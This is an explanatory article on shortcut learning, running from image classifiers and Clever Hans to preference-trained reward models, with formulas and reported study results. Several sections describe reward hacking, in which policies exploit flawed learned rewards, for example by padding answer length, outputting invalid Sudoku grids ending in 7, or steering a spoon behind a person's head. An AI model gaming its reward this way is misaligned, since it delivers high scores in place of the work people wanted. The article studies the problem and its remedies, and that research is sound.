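# Shortcut learning, from image classifiers to reward models

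## What shortcut learning means, and what a reward model is

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model scores well on tests by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer, then makes mistakes when the two no longer occur together. The standard examples and most of the vocabulary come from research on image recognition. Later work applied both to reward models, which score a language model's answers according to what people seem to prefer.

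The usual example of shortcut learning involves cows. An image classifier learns from a large set of labelled pictures, and most photographs of cows also show grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with the labels a commercial tagging service gave them. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service listed "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For two pictures of cows by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels. The service labelled one of them "water", "beach" and "seashore", and its closest label for the other was "mammal".

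To measure the failure, Beery and colleagues used images from camera traps, which biologists fix in one spot in the wild and which heat or movement sets off. Because the cameras don't move, each location has its own nearly constant background. They trained a neural network on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken on other days at the same ten locations and on images from nine new ones. The network mislabelled 19.06% of the animal images at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. When they cropped every image to a box around the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping removed most of the scenery and about half of the gap in percentage points, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so the background probably explains only part of the gap.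 Some cameras used infrared and others a white flash, for instance, and cropping doesn't remove that difference. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these images, together with pictures from the Serengeti, to evaluate a model built for geographical shift.

### A horse, and a classifier of horses

The problem is older than computers. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Hans that tapped out the answers to sums, named dates and spelled words. Hans also answered people other than his owner, which made a deliberate trick less likely. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation and described how he did so in his book *Clever Hans*, which was translated into English in 1911.

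Pfungst first varied what the questioner knew. Hans was shown a numeral on a card and had to tap that number. He was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the numeral, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present did. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. The horse was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. Hans was responding to head movements. Questioners bent forward a little to watch the hoof, then jerked their heads very slightly upward when the count reached the number they expected. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Finally, Pfungst tested this by producing wrong answers on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14.

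Hans had learned a rule that gave the right answer whenever the questioner knew the answer, and at ordinary exhibitions the questioner nearly always did. More exhibitions of the same kind would only have made it seem more likely that he could do arithmetic.

A century later, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing twenty kinds of object. One of their two classifiers was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that doesn't use a neural network. It condenses the local edge patterns of an image into a long list of numbers and separates the classes with a linear rule. To see what it relied on, they used a method that divides the classifier's score for a class among the pixels. A heatmap of the pixels' shares shows which parts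 of the picture raised the score for "horse".

For many horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted a photographer's source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images in both the training and test sets had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a picture, the classifier no longer detected a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it detected one. The test scores did not reveal this reliance on the tag. Average precision measures how reliably a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% on this measure, and a neural network that ignored the tag scored 81.60%.

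The tag appeared on a fifth of the images, so it cannot by itself explain a score of 80%. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps by similarity, they found four strategies: detecting the horse with its rider, detecting hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, and detecting the tag in two positions, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The neural network had first trained on a much larger and more varied image collection, which they believe is why it attended to the horse. But it partly relied on border padding to identify aeroplanes. The padding was added to make the pictures square, and in aeroplane pictures it was mostly plain blue.

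### The definition

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, brought such cases under one definition. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. They reach this definition by starting with all possible decision rules and discarding some at each step, which they illustrate with a toy task where a small network must tell stars from moons.

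In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. A rule that labels a picture "star" whenever it contains a white pixel fails even on the training pictures, because moons have white pixels too. Other rules fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures made in the same way, which is called overfitting. At least three rules work on both sets of pictures. They classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. No test on pictures of the same kind can distinguish these rules. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained had used position, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when they moved the shapes.

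Let $P$ be the distribution the training examples come from, $Q$ a shifted distribution, and $\mathrm{err}_P(f)$ and $\mathrm{err}_Q(f)$ the error rates of a rule $f$ on $P$ and $Q$.

- An overfitted rule has low error on the training examples themselves and high $\mathrm{err}_P(f)$.
- A shortcut has low $\mathrm{err}_P(f)$ and high $\mathrm{err}_Q(f)$.
- The intended rule has low error on both.

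An ordinary held-out test set is a random portion of the same data, so it estimates $\mathrm{err}_P(f)$ and detects overfitting but not shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that their horse classifier had "overfitted" the benchmark, but by this definition it had taken a shortcut, because it did well on test images it had never seen.

The choice of $Q$ matters because every rule fails under some shift, and a star detector is no worse for failing on white noise. The shift has to be one that the designer cares about. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ask that such a test have a well-defined intended solution, though they concede that what counts as intended lies "in the eye of the beholder". They cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible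 on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. Someone who used it only in the original hospitals might never have noticed, but the failure ruled out selling it to other hospitals.

A core feature is a property that the label is meant to depend on, such as the animal's shape. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not meant to determine it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a spurious correlation as one that links the label to a feature irrelevant to the intended task, and a shortcut as occurring when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. This is slightly wider than the definition by failure, because it includes a classifier that gives grass some weight but still finds the cow on the beach. Here "shortcut" keeps the narrower sense of a rule that fails when its cue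 no longer goes with the label.

The survey also sorts spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world itself. Cows stand on grass more often than on sand, so even a random sample of the world's cows would contain that correlation. Others come from how the data was collected, like the photographer's tag in the horse pictures, and better sampling can remove them. It can't remove the correlation between cows and grass, which is spurious only because of how the task is defined. For a program meant to recognise pasture, grass would be the core feature.

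Shortcuts also differ from adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes computed for one particular image to flip a model's answer. Nobody designed the photo of the cow on the beach to fool the classifier, and many other beach photos would work as well. The distinction isn't sharp, though. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, because the invisible changes alter patterns that do predict the label in ordinary images. The tag on the sports car falls somewhere between the two, since an experimenter added it to fool the model but had found it in the data.

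### Reward models

A language model can produce many answers to one prompt, and there is no formula for identifying the good ones, so developers collect human comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The chosen and rejected answers form a preference pair. Suppose the prompt is "Which planet has the shortest day?" One answer correctly names Jupiter and explains how astronomers measure its rotation, in 200 words. The other names Saturn, in 50 words. The annotator chooses the first.

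A reward model turns many thousands of such choices into a scoring function. It is usually itself a language model, with the part that predicts the next word replaced by one that outputs a single number. Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it computes a score $r(x,y)$. Annotators never supply such a number, so the training procedure has to get from scores to choices. The common way is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that one answer beats another depend on the difference between their scores:

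$$\Pr(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability: a difference of zero gives one half, and large positive differences approach one. The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the person actually made:

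$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average of $L$ over all pairs as small as possible.

If the reward model gives the Jupiter answer from the planets example a score of 2.0 and the Saturn answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, the model puts the chance that a person prefers the Jupiter answer at 82%. The annotator did prefer it, so the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20. Had the annotator chosen the Saturn answer, the loss would have been $-\log 0.18$, or about 1.70, and training on the pair would have pushed the two scores together much more strongly than it now pushes them apart. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same results. The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning.

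Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs from the same collection and count how often the chosen answer gets the higher score. They then put the score to work on a second model, the policy, which is the language model they want to improve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In its usual form the procedure maximises

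$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the one has moved from the other, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A simpler option leaves the policy's parameters alone, draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both options spare the developers from asking a person about every sample. Both also search for whatever the reward model scores highly, and a policy that searches hard enough can end up with high scores for poor answers, which researchers call overoptimisation.

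Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces the score $r(x,y)$ with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, and it can learn a misleading cue from the pairs just as a separate reward model can.

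Length is the simplest such cue. Suppose a program scores an answer by counting its words and dividing by 100. It gives the 200-word answer about Jupiter 2.0 and the 50-word answer about Saturn 0.5, the same scores as in the worked example. Its loss on that pair is therefore 0.20, the same as for a careful judge of astronomy who gave those scores. If the chosen answer is usually the longer one throughout a collection, the program will also do well on the held-out pairs. This example corresponds to the cow example as follows.

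| | Image classifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | one photograph | a prompt with two answers |
| Label | the animal's name | the answer a person chose |
| Core feature | the animal's shape | the answer's quality, such as its correctness |
| Spurious feature | the background | the answer's length |
| Pattern in the data | most cows stand on grass | most chosen answers are the longer ones |
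| Shortcut | grass, therefore cow | longer, therefore better |
| Case that exposes it | a cow on a beach | a short correct answer against a long wrong one |

Swapping the lengths in the planets example produces the last case. The correct answer now names Jupiter in 50 words, and the wrong one discusses Saturn for 200. The word counter gives the wrong answer 2.0 and the right one 0.5, and predicts an 82% chance that a person will prefer the Saturn answer.

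## How the idea reached reward models

The idea passed from image recognition to reward models indirectly. By 2018, language researchers had run into the same failure and built tests for it. Early studies of misleading cues in learned rewards drew on that work and on robotics. Later studies, starting in late 2024, referred explicitly to the vision literature.

### Classifiers that read half the input

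In natural language inference, a system reads one sentence, the premise, and labels a second, the hypothesis, as an entailment (definitely true given the premise), a contradiction (definitely false) or neutral (possibly true). For SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of such pairs, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailment is that at least three people are on the dock, the neutral hypothesis is that the woman sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she takes no money for them.

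In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed that workers used such recipes often enough for a classifier to predict many labels from the hypothesis alone. Their simple text classifier, trained and tested without the premises, labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against a baseline of about 35%. Words like "nobody" and "never" were signs of contradiction, and generic words like "animal" were signs of entailment. Length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer.

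Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artefacts. They then retested three stronger systems, scoring them separately on the examples the half-input classifier had got right (easy) and those it had got wrong (hard). On SNLI, the best system scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. It must have used the premise to some extent to do that well on the hard examples, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability at the task.

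Gururangan and colleagues warned that models would "exploit shortcuts in the data" two years before Geirhos and colleagues published their definition of the term. They cited similar findings about systems that answer questions about pictures. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists other names for the problem: "statistical irregularities", "partial-input heuristics" and "hypothesis-only bias". Researchers still use the test. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that half-input classifiers also succeed on hypotheses written by language models, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that negation words are still the leading cue for contradiction.

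A half-input classifier can show that the data contains a shortcut, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to check whether models use such shortcuts. They introduced the problem with an example from vision, in which a network labels a monkey holding a guitar as a human because guitars appear with humans in its training pictures. In language, the main shortcut they suspected was the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of words from the premise. MultiNLI's training set contains 2,158 examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it.

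McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 examples in HANS from templates. The examples cover this rule and two narrower versions of it, and in half of them the rule gives the wrong answer. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge". Four systems that had done well on MultiNLI got almost everything right where the rules worked, but most of their scores were below 10% where the rules failed, when guessing would have given 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on examples that swapped subject and object. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the failures, so gaps in MultiNLI had caused at least some of them.

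### Stress tests become a theory

Language researchers also used "stress tests", in which they changed something irrelevant in a text and checked whether the prediction moved. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this practice into a definition. Let $Z$ be information that should not affect the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with all else unchanged. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

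$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

If $Z$ is length, an invariant reward model gives a short and a long version of the same answer the same score.

Ordinary data almost never contains both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences of invariance that could be checked without them. These consequences depend on whether the label affected the text or the text affected the label. A film reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes a review to explain it, so the label comes first. In that case, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of $Z$ among texts with the same label. Shoppers read a review before voting on whether it is helpful, so the text comes first. In that case, if $Z$ and the votes are associated only through a common cause, the output must be independent of $Z$ across all texts. Veitch and colleagues enforced the appropriate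 condition by adding a penalty to the training loss, the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of $Z$.

They tested this on Amazon reviews, with sentiment as $Z$. In only 30% of the training data did sentiment match the label, with positive reviews labeled "helpful" and negative ones "unhelpful". When they raised this to 80% in the test data, a classifier trained without the penalty did worse than chance. The penalty that suited the data made classifiers more robust but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. On a task where the label came first, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives. For MultiNLI, Veitch and colleagues used a measure from Sagawa and colleagues (2020), the accuracy on the worst group when the examples are divided by label and by whether they contain negation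 words. The penalty for label-first data improved this accuracy considerably.

Most preference labels resemble the helpfulness votes, because annotators read the answers before choosing between them. In MultiNLI, workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, so a penalty that worked there may not work on preference pairs.

At least two of the four authors, Jacob Eisenstein and Alexander D'Amour, went on to work on reward models. Both helped write *Helping or Herding?* (2024), which studies ensembles of reward models. According to its subtitle, ensembles mitigate reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward, but do not eliminate it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied a different remedy, the invariance penalty, to reward models. Their method, Causal Reward Modeling, uses maximum mean discrepancy to discourage a reward model from relying on length or on sycophancy, the habit of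 agreeing with the user.

### Learned rewards for robots and puzzles

Robotics researchers came to the problem through imitation learning, where a system copies an expert and may copy the wrong regularities. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) borrowed that field's term "causal confusion" and investigated whether rewards learned from comparisons have the same weakness.

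Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label pairs of recorded movements. They trained a reward model on 52,326 such pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Held-out pairs the reward model ranked correctly | Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | Success of the policy trained on the true reward |
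|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward scored the failing policies above the successful ones (45.0 against 3.4 on the reaching task), so poor optimisation doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding data, nearly every movement brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions tracked the actual distance. The reward model used the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, and the policy therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Its reward model had learned to use joint speeds, which played no part in the true reward, and performance improved as Tien and colleagues removed more of these irrelevant inputs.

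These rewards took positions and speeds as inputs, and a computer supplied the labels. The experiments therefore isolate the failure but provide little evidence of how often it occurs with human judgements of text. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) continued this line of work under the name "reward confusion".

Later in 2022, *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, by Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, applied the language of spurious correlation to rewards for text generators. In one experiment, a generator had to complete a Sudoku grid, and its reward was the output of a classifier that estimated whether the grid was valid. Of the classifier's million training examples, 500 were invalid grids labeled "valid", and these were the only examples that ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-out grids, but it also accepted all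 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tested. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator that only imitated the examples labeled "valid", including the mislabeled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

### Length as the whole reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard procedure for language models, and asked how much of its benefit came from longer answers. They cited the work on inference data, including the paper by Gururangan and colleagues, as an earlier example of dataset artefacts.

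They used three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack pairs answers from technical forums and derives the preference from users' upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers to each prompt and was told to make one of them, for example, unhelpful. The label therefore came before the text, as in SNLI. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a policy, starting from models with seven billion parameters. Language models acting as simulated annotators compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model.

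| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length, for answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer, before and after training the policy | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
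| Win rate of the policy trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of the policy trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

To separate the effect of length from other effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the average score rose within each band. On WebGPT, it barely rose. A larger share of the gain remained on Stack, possibly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

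Then they discarded the reward model and rewarded length itself, with

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when the answer reaches a target length $L$ of 156, 250 or 120 tokens for the three collections in turn. The policies trained this way did about as well as those trained on the learned reward.

The simulated annotators may have favored long answers, as Singhal and colleagues warn, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers from the starting model was longer on average than the length-trained policy's answers, but won far less often. Removing the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point, made the answers longer and cut the win rates to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by making them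 more descriptive. The experiment therefore shows that, by this measure, a learned reward achieved little that a reward for length alone could not, but it doesn't show that the longer answers were worse.

Gururangan and colleagues had proposed balancing artefacts across labels instead of deleting examples, and Singhal and colleagues tried a version of this. They removed pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost at every length difference. The correlation with length fell to about zero on WebGPT and Stack but remained 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy on WebGPT dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The result on Stack was encouraging, as a policy trained on the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens and beat the standard one 57% of the time.

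To see why balancing didn't always work, they used dataset cartography, which tracks a model's confidence on each training example during training. Swabha Swayamdipta, the second author of the 2018 paper on artefacts, had led the work that introduced the technique. In most pairs, the reward models barely favoured either response. When they were confident, they mostly favoured the longer response, even when it was the wrong choice.

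Later work has added other cues and found that newer models still have the problem. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes preferences that depend on the prompt from "artifacts" that don't, such as formatting and emojis. This resembles the half-input test, with the prompt in place of the premise. In *DynaCF* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and tested it on the RM-Bench benchmark. It ranked 91.3% of the easy comparisons correctly but only 41.3% of the hard ones, where surface cues are a poor guide. An eight-billion-parameter model reached 49.8% on the hard ones, about the same as guessing.

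### The explicit borrowing

In November 2024 the AI researcher Lilian Weng, in *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, described shortcut learning in classifiers as closely related to reward hacking. She cited Geirhos and colleagues and gave the example of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Deng and Yang (2024) opened an essay dated 23 December with her remark and set out to develop it. They coined the term "data-induced reward hacking" for cases in which preference data, and training on a fixed set of it, reinforce a spurious feature, and they gave length as an example. They were applying a concept from vision research to a failure that Singhal and colleagues had measured fourteen months earlier.

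In October 2025, Ye, Zheng and Zhang, in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, recast reward hacking in general as shortcut learning, and traced the concept to classifiers that rely on backgrounds or texture. They also took over the definition. With $P$ as the training distribution and $Q$ as one where the spurious feature no longer goes with the chosen answer, a reward model has learned a shortcut if

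$$\Pr_Q\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big] \ll \Pr_P\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big].$$

This is the definition for classifiers, with correctly ranked pairs in place of correctly labelled pictures.

The methods were harder to transfer. Ye and colleagues point out that leading remedies for classifiers compare performance across groups of examples with different spurious features, so someone must annotate those features. Preference datasets rarely have such annotations. Their own method, PRISM (unrelated to the PRISM dataset of human preferences), instead penalises scores that track measurable cues such as length and tone.

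The 2026 papers borrow from earlier work to different degrees. In May, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, cited Geirhos and colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues for the problem, but argued that existing theory covers losses on single examples and does not extend to comparisons. They developed a theory for pairs and a remedy that trains on ties, which are pairs of equally good answers. *DynaCF*, from June, also cites Geirhos and colleagues for the idea, but in practice its method is closer to the stress tests that Veitch and colleagues formalised. It edits surface features of the chosen answer and gives less weight to pairs whose score difference changes a lot.

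Methods could also spread without the term "shortcut learning". Tien and colleagues took their vocabulary from imitation learning, but they diagnosed the spinning robot with gradient saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward responds to each input. These maps are closely related to the heatmaps that revealed the classifier's reliance on the photographer's tag in the horse pictures.

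## Shortcuts in a comparison of two answers

The definition of a shortcut applies to preference pairs almost unchanged. But because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, a reward model can't learn some of the shortcuts that an image classifier can, and others are harder to spot in the data.

### What cancels

Any score can be split into a part that depends only on the prompt, a part that depends only on the answer, and a part that depends on the combination:

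$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$$

Subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's removes $a(x)$, because both answers have the same prompt:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \big[b(y_c) - b(y_r)\big] + \big[c(x,y_c) - c(x,y_r)\big]$$

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses the older notation, which gives each item a strength $\lambda = e^{r}$. An item's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Adding $a(x)$ to both scores multiplies both strengths by $e^{a(x)}$, so the chances stay the same. DPO relies on this too. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) note in *Selective Tie Learning* that DPO's implicit score contains a normalising term that depends on the prompt, and that this term cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt.

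Comparing two answers to the same prompt rules out one kind of shortcut. The pneumonia classifier could use the different rates of the disease at different hospitals. A reward model would do the equivalent if it recognised where a prompt came from and used how good the answers from that source usually are. That would not help it choose between the two answers, because both come with the same prompt and exactly one of them wins whatever the source.

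The effect of an interaction between prompt and answer doesn't cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared. If annotators like long answers to programming questions and short answers to small talk, a reward model can learn to add points for length only when the prompt is about programming. A long answer to a programming question then gets a larger bonus than a short one. Sycophancy is also an interaction, since an answer agrees or disagrees with something the user wrote in the prompt.

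A property of the answers also cancels if both answers have it to the same degree. If every answer in a collection opens with "Certainly", training never changes the weight on that word in a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features. However common a feature is among the chosen answers, it affects the loss only in pairs where the two answers differ in it.

For the same reason, the label "chosen" describes how an answer compares with one particular rival, unlike a class such as "cow", which describes a single image. The 200-word answer about Jupiter might win against a 50-word answer and lose to a better one of 400 words. Exchanging the two answers in a comparison reverses both the label and the sign of every feature difference.

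### Answer order

The usual kind of reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't learn to favour whichever comes first. Annotators may still favour the answer they see first. If the order is random, this bias mostly adds noise to the labels. But if one system's answers always come first, the bias makes the labels favour that system, and a reward model can learn to prefer its style.

A judge that reads both answers together has no such protection. It computes something like $f(x, y_1, y_2)$, and its verdict can change when $y_1$ and $y_2$ are swapped. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to read descriptions of two hotels, A and B, and pick the better one. When they reversed the spurious correlations at test time, its accuracy was 55.7% for hotel A and 72.8% for hotel B. If these figures group the test pairs by the right answer, the model favoured the second hotel.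 Presenting every pair in both orders would test this directly.

### What a linear reward model learns

To find out when a spurious feature gets weight, Moya and colleagues analysed a model simple enough to solve with algebra. It describes each answer, together with its prompt, by a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, and its score is the weighted sum $\theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. Some of the numbers are core features, which they call causal, and the others are spurious. With the feature difference $\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_c) - \phi(x,y_r)$, the loss for one pair is

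$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\theta^\top \Delta\phi\big).$$

The derivation uses DPO, where $\theta$ is the change from the starting model's weights. Setting $\beta = 1$ and the starting weights to zero turns the DPO loss into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for a linear reward model, so the results apply to both.

The outcome depends on two averages over the training distribution:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

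The mean feature difference $\mu$ is the average amount by which the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one in each feature. The second-moment matrix $\Sigma$ contains the average square of each feature difference and the average product of every two differences. If an annotator had chosen the other answer, every feature difference in that comparison would change sign, but the squares and products would stay the same. So $\Sigma$ depends only on which answers were paired, while $\mu$ also depends on which ones the annotators chose.

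Training follows the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\big]\,\Delta\phi.$$

The factor in square brackets is the probability the model gives to the rejected answer, so pairs the model gets wrong count for more. At the start, this probability is one half for every pair, and the average gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$. Any spurious feature with a nonzero mean difference therefore gains weight from the first step.

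It may lose that weight again later, so Moya and colleagues looked for the point where training settles. The logistic function prevents an exact formula, but for small score differences $z$ it is close to a straight line, with $1 - \sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$. The error is below 0.02 as long as $z$ is between $-1$ and 1. With this approximation, the average gradient becomes $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu + \tfrac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\theta$, which is zero when

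$$\Sigma\,\theta^* = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

This is the linearised optimum. Now take one core and one spurious feature, each with a second moment of 1. Write $m$ for the average product of their differences, which is called the cross moment, and set $\beta = 1$. The solution is

$$\theta_c^* = \frac{2(\mu_c - m\,\mu_s)}{1-m^2}, \qquad \theta_s^* = \frac{2(\mu_s - m\,\mu_c)}{1-m^2}.$$

The spurious weight has two parts. Moya and colleagues call the part with $\mu_s$ mean spurious bias, which arises when the spurious feature is, on average, greater in chosen answers. They call the part with $m\,\mu_c$ correlation leakage, which comes from the link between the spurious and the core feature. In their main theorem, which covers any number of features, the spurious weights are "generically" nonzero if no feature difference is an exact combination of the others and either the spurious means or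 the cross moments are nonzero.

### Correctness and length

As an example of the formula, suppose that in every pair exactly one answer is correct and exactly one is long. For both correctness and length, the difference is $+1$ if the chosen answer has the property and $-1$ if the rejected answer has it. The squared differences are all 1, so both second moments are 1. If the correct answer is also the long one in 75% of pairs, the product of the two differences is $+1$ in those pairs and $-1$ in the rest, so the cross moment is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. If annotators choose the correct answer 70% of the time, the core mean is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

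The remaining quantity is how often they choose the long answer, and the table compares rates of 65% and 60%. It also lists the weights that minimise the exact loss, without the straight-line approximation.

| | Long answer wins 65% of pairs | Long answer wins 60% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious mean $\mu_s$ | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Linearised weight on correctness | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Linearised weight on length | 0.27 | 0 |
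| Exact weight on correctness | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Exact weight on length | 0.30 | 0 |
| Correct answer wins when it is the long one | 73% | 70% |
| Correct answer wins when it is the short one | 60% | 70% |

In both collections, the long answer is usually correct and wins more often than it loses, but the reward model uses length only in the left-hand one. The last two rows show that a correct answer in that collection is more likely to win if it is long. In the right-hand collection, the correct answer wins 70% of the time whether it is long or short. Long answers win 60% of the pairs there only because they are more often correct, so length doesn't improve the predictions of a model that can already identify the correct answer.

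A count of how often the longer answer wins can't show whether annotators liked length or whether the better answers happened to be longer. For instance, Singhal and colleagues reported that the longer answer won 59.6% of the time in Stack, which is consistent with either explanation.

When length and correctness go together ($m > 0$) and correct answers tend to win, the leakage term in the formula is negative. The name "leakage" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that weight meant for correctness spills over to length. In the left-hand collection, the mean bias contributes $+0.80$ and the leakage $-0.53$. If the long answer won exactly half the time and everything else stayed the same, only the leakage would remain, and length would get a weight of $-0.53$. Long answers that are usually correct would win this rarely only if annotators disliked length. So a dataset in which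 long answers win half the time can still teach a reward model to penalise length.

### Why more data may not help

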